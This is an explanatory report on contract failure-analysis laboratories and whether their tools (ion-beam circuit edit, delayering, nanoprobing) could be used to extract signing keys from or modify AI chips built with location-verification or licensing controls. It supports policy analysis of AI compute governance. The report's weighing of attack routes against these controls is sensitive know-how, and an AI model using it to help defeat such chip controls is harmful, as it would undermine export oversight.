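# Contract failure-analysis laboratories and attacks on governed AI chips

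## What failure-analysis laboratories do and why AI chip controls raise questions about them

Failure analysis means finding out why a chip does not work. An engineer tests the chip electrically, narrows the fault down to a region, then opens the package and examines that region under a microscope to find the cause. Large chipmakers have their own laboratories for this. Smaller firms send chips to contract laboratories, which are independent companies that do the work for a fee. Large chipmakers also use them when their own laboratories are full.

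Failure analysis matters to AI policy because governments and chipmakers have begun to put controls on AI chips, so that a chip might report which country it is in or run only with permission. Defeating a control built into the silicon takes much the same equipment, and many of the same skills, as looking for a fault. Security engineers use the term "invasive attack" for physically opening a chip to read or change its protected contents.

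### How chips are made and why they fail

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs its processors but does not manufacture them. Its engineers send layout data, a confidential map of every wire and transistor, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan has been the main foundry for Nvidia's AI processors. The foundry builds the transistors on a silicon wafer, then adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them. A packaging firm, or the foundry's own packaging division, saws the wafer into individual chips and mounts each on a base that carries power and signals. For an AI processor, it also places stacks of memory, bought from another supplier, beside the chip.

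Chips can fail because of problems in their design, manufacture, handling or use. A particle lands on the wafer and breaks a wire a few tens of nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A designer leaves too little margin in a circuit, so it works on most chips but fails on those that came out of the foundry slightly slow. Solder joints crack because the materials around them expand at different rates as the chip heats. A technician touches a pin, and static electricity burns through an insulating layer. Some chips pass every test and fail two years later, after the current has gradually pushed metal atoms along a wire until the wire broke. Most of these faults look alike from the outside because the chip either stops working or gives wrong answers.

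### The main techniques

*EAG assists Global Semiconductor Alliance Incubation team* (2019) lists the services of EAG Laboratories, a Silicon Valley laboratory that belongs to the testing group Eurofins. Its failure analysis runs from Level 1, which does not damage the chip, to Level 3, which isolates the fault and identifies the root cause. How far a job goes depends on what the customer needs to know and how many samples it can spare.

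Material analysis measures the structure and composition of a chip's layers, usually by electron microscopy and surface analysis. A foundry may order it even when nothing has failed, to check that a film has the specified thickness and purity. One method EAG lists, secondary ion mass spectrometry, uses ions to knock atoms off a surface and measures their masses, which shows how the impurities in the silicon vary with depth.

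A focused ion beam (FIB) tool uses a beam of ions to image a chip, cut into it and deposit material on it at nanometre scale. The ions are heavy enough to knock atoms loose, so the beam cuts into the chip wherever it lingers. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam breaks the gas down and leaves metal or insulator on the surface.

In circuit edit, an operator uses a focused ion beam to cut or add connections inside a finished chip. A designer who suspects a wiring error can pay to have a single sample repaired and see whether it then works. EAG advertises this service at a small fraction of the price of a new batch of wafers. The operator normally needs layout data for the area, because the wires are buried and far too small to find by eye.

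Delayering means removing a chip's layers one at a time, by polishing, chemicals or plasma, to examine each one. It exposes defects deep in the wiring. With enough time, a laboratory can also use it to photograph every layer and work out the circuit without the designer's layout.

Nanoprobing means touching individual transistors or wires with very fine needles to measure them electrically. It usually follows delayering, since the needles have to reach the metal contacts. The resulting current and voltage curves distinguish a faulty transistor from its healthy neighbours.

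Delayering and nanoprobing normally ruin the sample. Circuit edit is the exception among invasive techniques, because it is meant to leave a chip that still runs but behaves differently. Whether the sample survives hardly matters to a customer with a dead chip, but it matters a great deal to an attacker. In a one-time extraction, the attacker takes from one chip a secret that is usable on many others, and can destroy a few samples in the process. Per-chip modification requires circuit edit or something like it, because the attacker must repeat the physical work on every chip and each one has to survive.

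### Why firms buy the analysis from outside

The most obvious reason to use a contract laboratory is cost. A good ion beam or transmission electron microscope costs millions of dollars, and a full laboratory needs several such machines, along with the rooms and service contracts to keep them running. EAG offers to fill its customers' "capital equipment gaps" in a notice about help for start-ups under a programme of the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade body. A start-up with one product could hardly justify buying the machines.

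Demand is also uneven. Failures come in bursts, when the first samples of a new design arrive or a large customer returns a bad batch, and an in-house machine sits idle between them. A contract laboratory has steadier work because it serves many clients. That work also keeps its specialists busy, and they are hard to find and slow to train. An operator who can reach one wire under ten layers of metal without damaging the rest usually has years of practice.

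An outside laboratory can also settle disputes over who is responsible for a chip's failure, because it has no stake in the answer. The designer bears the loss if the design is at fault, but the foundry or packaging firm may owe replacements if the fault lies in the process. Each side has or could have its own laboratory, but neither will readily accept the other's findings.

EAG also sells support for patent litigation over semiconductor products. In an infringement dispute, the chip being examined often comes from the other side, so a laboratory that takes such work will sometimes lawfully open a product its customer did not design. Together with the start-up customers, this work makes an attacker harder to spot, because neither an unknown young company nor a customer with someone else's chip and no layout data is unusual in itself.

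### What a governed chip is

A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that reports, limits or disables certain uses. Policy writers often call these mechanisms "hardware-enabled mechanisms". The argument for them starts from the weakness of export control on paper, since officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has left the exporter. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

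Location verification addresses this directly. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, or "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that comes back within two thousandths puts the chip at most 300 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the true distance is smaller. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is confirming that the reply came from this chip and not from some other computer in the right country. In practice, the chip does this by signing its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere.

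Usage licensing goes further by making a chip's operation depend on an active licence. In the version that CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up its licence as it computes and slows down or stops when the licence runs out, so the holder must keep getting renewals from the issuer. A smuggled chip would run for a while and then lose its value. The issuer could also require the latest security fixes to be installed before each renewal.

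*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes an off-switch designed by the researcher James Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and withholds a piece of essential logic unless the licence is valid. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. The survey also describes a rival design that puts one "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. This design is easier to harden, but an attacker would have to defeat only one component instead of finding and disabling thousands of blocks. How well either design would withstand a laboratory depends on its tamper resistance, and CNAS notes that makers of existing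 commercial mechanisms do not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### What exists in December 2026

Some products now include location checking, in a fairly mild form. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, offers it for free, and uses it to monitor more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip). The software tracks the health of a customer's machines and uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. It estimates location using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas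 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

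Fleet Intelligence is a managed software service that reports on chips, not a lock inside them, so a chip that drops out of the system keeps computing. Nvidia would notice that it had stopped reporting, and says it will also continue visiting customers' sites to check that the products are still there. A smuggler would probably try to deceive the software or the inspectors long before attacking the chip with an ion beam. The part of the system that a laboratory could attack is whatever secret the chip uses to prove its identity.

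No US law yet requires on-chip controls, but one may be close. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require safeguards on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, it was due to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) carried Politico's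 account of the endorsement. Congress still had to vote on the package, and the president still had to sign it.

Even if it becomes law, the act may not produce governed chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Pings are one option among several, and the Commerce Department would choose. The department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, a deadline that also appears in an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that a smuggler with notice can move the evidence. The Malaysian case supports this objection, since those chips stayed in a real data centre only until the inspectors had seen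 them. But if the department chooses only audits, there would be no mechanism on the chip for a contract laboratory to attack.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether stronger measures are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond, so the claim rests on his word, though the November announcement makes it easier to believe.

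Usage licensing for AI chips remains a proposal. Foster plans a bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. CNAS notes that some firms already sell operating licences through which they can switch off particular chip features remotely. Offline licensing also requires the chip to count its own work in a way the owner cannot falsify. The H100 already has counters that could count this work, but Ansari considers them the weakest choice against an adversary because their makers built them for debugging and left them accessible to firmware.

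Ansari puts on-chip metering in the category that still "requires R&D", and counts enforcement hardware such as the off-switch among the least mature mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would reach data centres four years after that, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The laboratories' tools will also change over that time, so their present abilities are only a rough guide to what a future off-switch would face.

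### Three questions about the laboratories

It matters whether contract laboratories are in mainland China because US controls aim to keep the most advanced chips out of the country, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into it. The best evidence of how many laboratories operate there is company filings and the firms' own lists of sites, which cover listed companies well and small private ones badly. The count also depends on whether one counts firms or buildings, and on whether one includes laboratories that only do material analysis.

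Customer screening means checking who a customer is, whether it may lawfully submit the chip, and what the work is for. Contracts and order forms show what a laboratory asks its customers to promise, and export-control law shows what it must check, but neither shows what the laboratory actually does when a chip arrives.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether someone could hire a failure-analysis laboratory to attack a governed chip. Service catalogues and technical papers help show whether the laboratory has the means, and experiments on protected chips help show whether those means are enough. Recorded cases would be the most direct evidence that a laboratory had taken such a job, but both parties would have good reason to keep it secret, so a short list of cases proves little. Threat analyses fill some of the gap with expert judgement about chips, most of which nobody has built yet.

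## What service catalogues and technical papers show the laboratories can do

Suppose a small firm has designed an AI processor, and a few of the first samples draw far too much current. The firm has no laboratory, so it sends two of the bad samples and a good one for comparison to a contract laboratory. It designed the chip, so it can provide almost anything the laboratory asks for.

Eurofins EAG's *Failure Analysis of Microelectronic Products and Systems* (2024) describes three levels of service. A customer can order a single technique, such as one X-ray scan, or a "turnkey" job, in which the laboratory confirms the fault, locates it and identifies the cause. The customer can also have EAG run the whole investigation and recommend a fix. The firm here would probably choose the turnkey job, since it does not yet know which techniques it needs.

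Besides the samples, the laboratory's engineers need to know how to power the chip, which test it failed and what the correct output would have been. Zhang (2023), of Nvidia, summarised an industry roadmap for work on the silicon itself in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*. Zhang divides the job into fault isolation, which narrows the search to a small area, and a later stage in which engineers find and explain the defective structure. Fault isolation depends heavily on the customer, because the diagnostic software compares the chip's wrong outputs with the designer's description of the circuit.

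### Imaging and electrical tests

The engineers begin with methods that leave the sample whole, because a badly placed first cut can destroy the evidence. Eurofins EAG's *Accelerating Development Cycles*, a service list from 2024, includes acoustic microscopy, which reflects ultrasound off gaps inside the package to show where its layers have separated. X-rays reveal cracked solder joints. In computed tomography (CT), the engineer takes X-ray images from many angles and a computer builds a three-dimensional model from them. These methods typically resolve details of about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), which is fine enough for a solder joint but much too coarse for a transistor. A drawing of the package helps, but the laboratory can do this imaging without layout data.

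The engineer next runs a simple electrical test, raising the voltage step by step and recording the current. A healthy chip gives a curve, because transistors let little current through until the voltage passes a threshold. A straight line suggests a short circuit, an unwanted connection that behaves like a wire.

Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, followed one real job through these steps. They took two Apple A12 processors out of iPhones, one good and one faulty, and rewired each to a custom board with a hole in the middle so they could examine both sides. The good chip gave a curve and the faulty one a straight line. They then used lock-in thermography, which switches the voltage on and off and uses an infrared camera to detect heat that pulses at the same rate. This filters out enough background to detect temperature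 changes as small as ten millionths of a degree. The faulty chip had a hot spot at the corner of a small component on the underside of its package.

Heat spreads, so a hot spot shows roughly where the energy goes but not how the current got there. To trace the current, the analysts used a quantum diamond microscope, which maps the magnetic field above it. The sensor is a diamond plate, four millimetres square in this case, with deliberate defects that glow red under green light. Microwaves dim the glow at frequencies that depend on the magnetic field, so a camera can record the field at every point at once, and a computer can then calculate the current. The current split between two paths in the good chip, but in the faulty one it followed a single path and stopped at the hot spot. A CT scan then showed a crack through the component that had joined power to ground.

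The result is convincing, but it covers one fault in one chip, and thermography had already located that fault. The diamond microscope then showed the current's path and distinguished the power line from the ground line. Bisgin and colleagues work for QuantumDiamonds, the Munich company that makes the tool. Integrated Service Technology (iST), a contract laboratory in Taiwan, prepared the test case and did the electrical tests, thermography and CT. The team reports no help from Apple, and such a crack is visible on an X-ray even without a map of the chip.

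iST now has one of these microscopes. BINDT's *QD deploys failure analysis technology at leading Taiwan semiconductor test house* (2026) carried the company's announcement in July that its QDm.1 system was fully operational at iST's site in Hsinchu, the first in Asia. QuantumDiamonds advertises it for stacked packages and for chips with power wiring on the back. The company gave no test results with the announcement, and seven months earlier Bisgin and colleagues had listed memory stacks and similar packages as future work. The *2025 Quantum Diamond Workshop Findings Report* (2025) offers some independent support: participants described faults in advanced packages that magnetic imaging had found and other tools had missed. The report calls the remaining barriers to wider use "more practical than conceptual".

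### Opening the package and narrowing the search

If the fault is in the silicon rather than the package, the laboratory has to open the sample. EAG lists acid, lasers, oxygen plasma and precision milling as ways to do this. An AI processor usually sits face down on its base under a metal lid, with its wiring underneath and the bare back of the silicon on top. The engineer removes the lid and grinds the silicon thinner. If this is done well, the chip still runs, although it sheds heat less evenly and needs careful cooling.

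Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an engineer can look through the back of the chip at the transistors while the chip is running. Light-emission microscopy records the faint glow that some faulty transistors give off. In another method, the engineer sweeps an infrared laser across the chip and monitors the supply current. When the beam warms a defective wire, the wire's resistance changes and the current shifts slightly. EAG offers lasers at 1,064 and 1,340 nanometres for this kind of work.

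Infrared wavelengths are long compared with a modern transistor, which limits how small an area the method can pick out. In 2023, ASM International, the professional society behind much of the field's literature, put the limit for light emission at about 240 nanometres. Several transistors fit into a spot of that size on a recent chip. Visible light can pick out smaller areas but does not travel far through silicon. To use visible light, an engineer would have to thin the chip to less than five micrometres, according to a November 2023 column in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, which calls this "highly challenging and risky".

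Layout data becomes important at this stage. The engineer lays the image of the chip over the designer's layout to narrow the bright spot to a short list of wires and transistors that could be at fault. The image and the layout have to line up to within a fraction of the spot's width. According to the November 2023 column, this has become harder because modern design rules keep the layout so regular that one patch of the chip looks much like the next. The programme of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025), a large conference for the field, includes a paper on aligning layout data with images of chips below 5 nm.

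### Delayering, nanoprobing and electron microscopy

The rest of the search normally destroys the sample. The engineer takes the chip off its base, turns it over and removes the wiring one layer at a time. A polishing wheel and chemicals were enough for older chips. Eurofins EAG's *Advancing Semiconductor Failure Analysis* (2024) describes these methods as no longer viable for the newest chips, whose layers are too thin. The company instead uses a focused beam of xenon ions, in a machine that also contains an electron microscope, so the operator can inspect each layer as it appears.

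EAG's beam can clear a window up to 200 micrometres on a side, about a twenty-thousandth of the area of a large AI processor, which covers about 800 square millimetres. A window that size is large enough to examine a fault whose position engineers already know, but searching the whole chip this way would be impractical. Laboratories have other ways to uncover larger areas, and the 2025 symposium included a paper on doing so evenly for both failure analysis and reverse engineering. Even in a small window, the layers do not always come off cleanly. Zhang notes that thick copper near the top wears away unevenly and that the beams' effects on the transistors below are not well documented.

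With the contacts exposed, the engineer can lower needles onto a suspect transistor, vary the voltage on its control terminal and record how much current passes. EAG's nanoprobing equipment has eight needles. Spirox, a distributor of laboratory equipment, sells needles less than 30 nanometres across for work on 3 nm chips. The engineer also relies on the layout here, because the exposed metal dots look nearly identical and only the layout shows which ones belong to the same transistor.

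Some faults escape this test because they appear only briefly while the chip is switching. Probing at very high frequencies can detect these faults. *ISTFA 2025 Nanoprobing and Scanning Probe Microscopy User Group* (2026), in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, describes a session on this technique attended by more than 100 specialists.

Nanoprobing matters because the next step, transmission electron microscopy, examines very little of the chip. The microscope can show individual rows of atoms, but only in a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through, and a slice through the wrong transistor won't show the defect. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* puts the success rate of physical analysis on the most advanced chips at under 5% without nanoprobing and over 90% with it. Thermo Fisher sells the equipment, so it may overstate the gap. Both rates are for finding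 defects in chips that no longer need to work, so they don't measure success at modifying chips.

According to Zhang, a slice must be less than 30 nanometres thick. The ion beam that cuts it has to stop at exactly the right depth to keep the defect inside the slice. For larger defects, a scanning electron microscope, which images surfaces, is enough. *A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis* (2026) describes using one on two chips that had shorts in their copper wiring. The researchers raised the power until the short glowed in the infrared. They then started cutting 50 to 100 micrometres away and moved the cut gradually towards the hot spot, imaging the exposed face with the electron microscope as they went.

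They stopped the power to the first chip as soon as the hot spot appeared, then cut into the chip and found a copper bridge between wires. They confirmed the metal from the X-rays it gave off under the electron beam. They let the current burn through the short on the second chip, and found a small cavity where the bridge had been. Some burnt-through shorts later reconnected, and the hot spot came back. A customer who tries to fix a board by "burning out" a short may therefore send in a chip that seems healthy when it arrives.

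### Circuit edit

The firm's chip might have a design error instead of a manufacturing defect. For example, a wire that should switch off one block of the processor might go to the wrong place. Circuit edit lets the designers try their correction on one chip before they pay millions of dollars for new masks (the plates that carry the chip's pattern) and wait months for new chips.

In its sheet *FIB Circuit and Debug* (2017, revised 2021), Eurofins EAG offers to rewire a chip with a gallium ion beam that has a resolution of 5 nanometres. The operator opens a small hole down to the wire, cuts it, and deposits metal to connect it to the right place. EAG can also change a circuit's resistance, or bring a buried signal up to a new pad on the surface where an ordinary probe can reach it.

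The 5-nanometre figure is the beam's resolution, and the holes it cuts are wider. Ions scatter when they strike the chip, and the walls of a deep hole erode while the operator works at the bottom. The finest wires on a 3 nm chip repeat at intervals of just over 20 nanometres, so a slightly wide hole reaches the neighbouring wire. ("3 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip.) EAG advertises edits at "leading edge technology nodes" but does not name a node, and it last revised the claim in 2021, so the claim is weak evidence about the chips of 2026.

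Circuit edit needs layout data more than any other step. The EAG sheet does not specify which files a customer must send, but the 2024 service list includes an ion beam with "GDS navigation", and GDS is a standard file format for chip layouts. The operator matches a few landmarks on the chip to the same landmarks in the file, and the machine can then move to any coordinate in the layout. The chip's designers usually choose the coordinates. They look for a stretch of wire with enough room around it and nothing important above it, and they know which nearby circuits the chip can work without. Without the file, a laboratory would have to reconstruct the layout of that area from another sample, which would turn a short job into a research project and leave errors in the result.

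EAG and Wintech Nano, another contract laboratory, do not publish how often edited chips still work, and Zhang does not give a figure for the industry. An edit can fail in many ways. The beam leaves electric charge behind, which can break down the thin insulation inside a transistor. Thinned silicon can crack, and a new connection may carry too little current. If each cut or connection worked nine times in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, a correction with five of them would succeed 59% of the time. That rate is acceptable for the firm in this example, which can send several chips and needs only one to work, but not for anyone who needs every chip to work.

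### What Wintech means by 3 nm

Wintech Nano (胜科纳米), headquartered in Suzhou, near Shanghai, built up these skills in stages, which its half-year report *2025年半年度报告* (2025) describes as a series of production lines. The founder won the first customers with circuit edit. Scanning electron microscopy and cross-sectioning followed around 2007, and transmission electron microscopy around 2018. Nanoprobing matured around 2024, and Wintech says it then became the first commercial laboratory in mainland China able to probe single transistors. A fifth line was in development, for launch in 2026 or 2027.

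Circuit edit is the most delicate of these operations, but it came first, when chips had much larger wires and fewer layers and an operator could reach most of the wires. It has become harder with each generation since, so Wintech's early success is weak evidence of what the company can edit today. In the first half of 2025, most of its revenue came from other services, namely transmission microscopy and nanoprobing.

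Wintech also states that its "coverage" of advanced manufacturing processes reaches 3 nm, and repeats this in its annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026). In both documents, the claim is about its analysis work as a whole. The list of services includes circuit edit but gives no node for it. The claim most naturally means that Wintech can get useful images and measurements from at least some parts of a 3 nm chip. This does not imply that it can edit a circuit at 3 nm. Imaging requires only one good slice, and the rest of the chip can be destroyed. An edit has to change one wire among billions without damaging anything around it, and the processor must still start up afterward.

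Wintech's list of research projects suggests some caution even about analysis. It includes a ten-million-yuan project to improve failure-analysis procedures for chips from 5 to 14 nm. By June 2025 Wintech had spent about a third of that budget and still classed the project as in development. A laboratory can serve customers while it improves its methods, so this does not contradict the 3 nm claim, but it suggests that the work is not yet routine. Wintech's statement that about 74% of its revenue came from "advanced" work is also less impressive than it sounds, because the category starts at 28 nm, a process more than a decade old, and includes advanced packaging, new materials and several types of specialised chip.

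### Stacked packages

The packaging alone makes an AI processor awkward to analyse. The processor shares its package with stacks of thin memory chips that have vertical wires running through them, and a slab of silicon called an interposer carries signals between the stacks and the processor. An engineer who wants to examine one chip has to uncover it without breaking the others. Removing a part can also bend the package, because the parts hold one another in tension.

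*Failure Analysis in Transition* (Kottur, Takia and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about a hundred people in the industry. Asked to choose the hardest design to analyse from a list of new ones, 54% chose hybrid bonding, which joins two chips face to face, copper to copper, without solder. The defects are tiny voids and misalignments at a joint buried between two pieces of silicon, and cutting through the joint can smear it or create new cracks. Another 24% chose gate-all-around transistors, a newer type in which the control terminal surrounds the channel, and 14% chose backside power.

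These percentages probably exaggerate hybrid bonding's lead. About 69% of respondents worked on stacked or multi-chip products, against 35% on advanced logic chips (they could name more than one), and people tend to report the problems they see. Only 16% came from failure-analysis laboratories. The answers still help show where current methods fall short. When Kottur and colleagues asked which methods most needed improvement, 72% chose those that leave the sample intact, which makes sense if opening a package can remove the evidence inside it.

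For gate-all-around transistors, 56% of respondents said the main difficulty was damage from the probes, and the other 44% said it was removing the layers without ruining the device.

### Power wiring on the back of the chip

On most chips, the power and signal wires are both on the front of the silicon. The newest manufacturing processes move the power wires to the back, which leaves more room for signal wires but puts metal over the side engineers used to look through. In 2023 ASM International warned that the main tools for fault isolation and circuit edit relied on access from the back and had no known alternative. Zhang expected the change to hamper circuit edit the most.

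Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that an engineer can no longer thin the silicon from the back, because grinding would destroy the power connections and the chip would not run. Instead, an ion beam has to open a small window without harming the chip's performance. Thermo Fisher was introducing a circuit-edit machine for this purpose, so it had a reason to stress the need for windows, but the conference papers describe the same problem.

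Chipmakers have since found partial answers. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a new sequence of steps that Intel built for chips with both features, combining new probes, new sample preparation methods and better electrical diagnosis. In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE*, Goh and Wu (2025) used lock-in thermography to find the failing area on a 2 nm chip with backside power, which worked because heat passes through metal that would block light. They had a test pattern written for the fault, a direct connection to the tester, and a new method for removing the metal on the back.

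Engineers can also try to reach the wiring from the front of the chip. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), which the 2026 conference programme lists for October, starts from the premise that laser probing and light emission "will no longer work" on these chips. An electron beam can read the voltage on a wire without touching it, but it needs a clear line of sight. Most high-performance chips have more than ten metal layers on the front, and most of the local wiring is in the lowest ones. The proposed method uses simulation and data about the chip's built-in test circuits to work out where a hole would reveal the most. On older chips, engineers could scan a large area through the back and see where it glowed, but with this method they need the designer's files to decide where to make the first hole.

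TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes, which Nvidia has used for its recent AI processors, still deliver power from the front of the chip, so most AI chips now in use do not have this problem. A governed chip that reaches data centres in the 2030s very likely would have it. Contract laboratories will probably have adapted to some extent by then, as they have to earlier generations. Wintech, for instance, has a project to write a standard procedure for destructive analysis of gate-all-around chips. But Intel solved the problem first for chips it designed itself, for which it had all the design files, and a laboratory will find it easier to do the same if its customers can supply those files.

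### Success rates and sites

Laboratories write service lists to attract customers, so they have an incentive to list the hardest job they have ever completed and leave out how many attempts it took. EAG and Wintech publish no success rates for any step, overall or by chip generation. The conference papers have a similar bias, since engineers tend to present the cases they solved.

The lists also don't show which site offers which service. EAG reports more than 20 facilities and 2,500 instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia, but has one service list for the whole company. A customer who needs an ion beam able to work on a 5 nm chip would have to ask which facility has it. Wintech names the cities where it has laboratories but not what each one can do, which matters when counting sites in mainland China. Some services on Wintech's list may also be done at outside laboratories, because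 it sends work out when its own machines are busy or, in a few cases, when it can't do the job itself.

Toolmakers' announcements fill a few of the gaps because they often name customers. Imina Technologies, a Swiss maker of nanoprobing equipment, announced that it had helped set up a nanoprobing service at Wintech's laboratory in Singapore, which would also serve as a showroom for the equipment. Suppliers issue such notices for publicity, and nobody issues one when a machine moves to another site or its only skilled operator leaves.

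## What company filings show about laboratories outside mainland China

Listed companies must publish audited accounts, which are firmer evidence than a service list. These accounts show what a laboratory company earns and spends and, in some cases, how much of its business comes from its largest customers. That share helps in judging whether a laboratory would help attack a governed chip, because a company that depends on a few chipmakers would risk losing orders by working against one of them.

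### The main companies

Three of the main contract laboratory companies, MA-tek, iST and Msscorps, are listed on Taiwan's stock markets and have their headquarters in or around Hsinchu, where TSMC is also based. The financial figures in the table come from Stock Analysis' *Materials Analysis Technology Inc. (TPEX:3587)* and *Integrated Service Technology Inc. (TPEX:3289)*, and from Quartr's *Msscorps (6830) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of doing the work. The staff counts come from the business database EMIS for MA-tek, Stock Analysis for iST, and Msscorps' investor slides (2026) for Msscorps.

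| Company | Staff | 2025 revenue | Growth on 2024 | Gross margin, 2024 | Gross margin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-tek | 1,193 (2023) | NT$5.5 billion (US$176 million) | 9% | 33% | 29% |
| iST | 913 (2025) | NT$4.8 billion (US$154 million) | 11% | 28% | 27% |
| Msscorps | 842 (2026) | NT$2.2 billion (US$69 million) | 11% | 27% | 23% |

MA-tek, short for Materials Analysis Technology, opened in 2002. Its entry in a trade catalogue, eTesters' *Materials Analysis Technology Inc*, lists nine services, including circuit edit and "Reverse Engineering of Benchmark Analysis", which normally means taking a competitor's product apart to learn how it works. In May 2026 the company had 16 laboratories and more than 8,500 clients, according to Washinmura's *MA-tek Invests NT$700 Million in Taiwan to Build AI Smart Testing Labs* (2026), a summary of a Central News Agency report. The laboratory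 count may be out of date, because JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, gave the same number in *MA-TEK JAPAN INC., a provider of contract analysis services for semiconductors* (2024), before MA-tek opened its newest Japanese laboratory.

That laboratory is in Hokkaido, where MA-tek opened it in February 2025 to take orders from Rapidus, a chipmaker that the Japanese government backs. Rapidus inaugurated its own factory there two months later. DIGITIMES's *News tagged MA-tek*, an index of the Taiwanese trade newspaper's reports, records that MA-tek also opened a laboratory in Kumamoto in September 2023, where its "major customer TSMC" was building a factory. A month later, Focus Taiwan's *MA-tek follows 'big clients' as operations expand around world* (2023) reported that MA-tek would open a laboratory in Arizona, near another TSMC factory. The Arizona laboratory had probably not opened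 by late 2024, because JETRO then counted laboratories in only three countries or regions, and Taiwan, Japan and mainland China already make three.

This expansion probably explains some of the fall in MA-tek's profit. Revenue grew in 2025, but direct costs grew by 16%, and gross profit fell from NT$1.68 billion to NT$1.58 billion. Chen's *MAtek's testing business grows with AI-era chip complexity, but profits fall* reports that net income also fell, despite record revenue in the fourth quarter. Revenue has kept rising since, reaching NT$558 million in June 2026, up 11% from a year earlier and the fourth monthly record in a row. DIGITIMES's *MA-tek hits record June revenue on rising AI chip testing demand* attributes this to work on AI chips.

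iST, the oldest of the three, dates from 1994. It is the laboratory that prepared the iPhone processors for the diamond-microscope test. Taipei Times (2025) called it the world's largest provider of semiconductor reliability tests, in which engineers run chips hot, cold or at high voltage for long periods to see how soon they fail. Much of that work does not involve opening a chip. But the company database entry Craft's *Integrated Service Technology* describes iST as a specialist in "debugging and modifying" integrated circuits, so it sells the invasive work too. iST made an operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 while it restructured, shedding a power unit and turning towards the validation of AI chips, as DIGITIMES's *Taiwan chip testing firm sheds power unit, pivots to AI validation* reported.

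Gino Leou founded Msscorps in 2005 and still runs it. The company had 12 facilities by February 2026, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Msscorps eyes annual growth with silicon photonics expansion*. The newest are in Silicon Valley, Japan and Shenzhen. More than 80% of its revenue comes from material analysis, and about a tenth comes from general failure analysis, which includes circuit edit. In its investor slides, Msscorps appears to offer circuit edit through the back of a 5 nm chip. This claim is more specific than EAG's and covers the chip generation that includes Nvidia's H100. Like EAG, Msscorps gives no success rate.

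Eurofins EAG belongs to Eurofins, a group that earns most of its money from testing food, medicines and the environment. Losing a large chipmaker as a customer would hurt EAG, but it would not threaten the group as it might threaten a company the size of Msscorps. *Eurofins EAG Laboratories*, a profile from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, gives an address in Sunnyvale, California, but no revenue or staff numbers for EAG's 20-odd sites.

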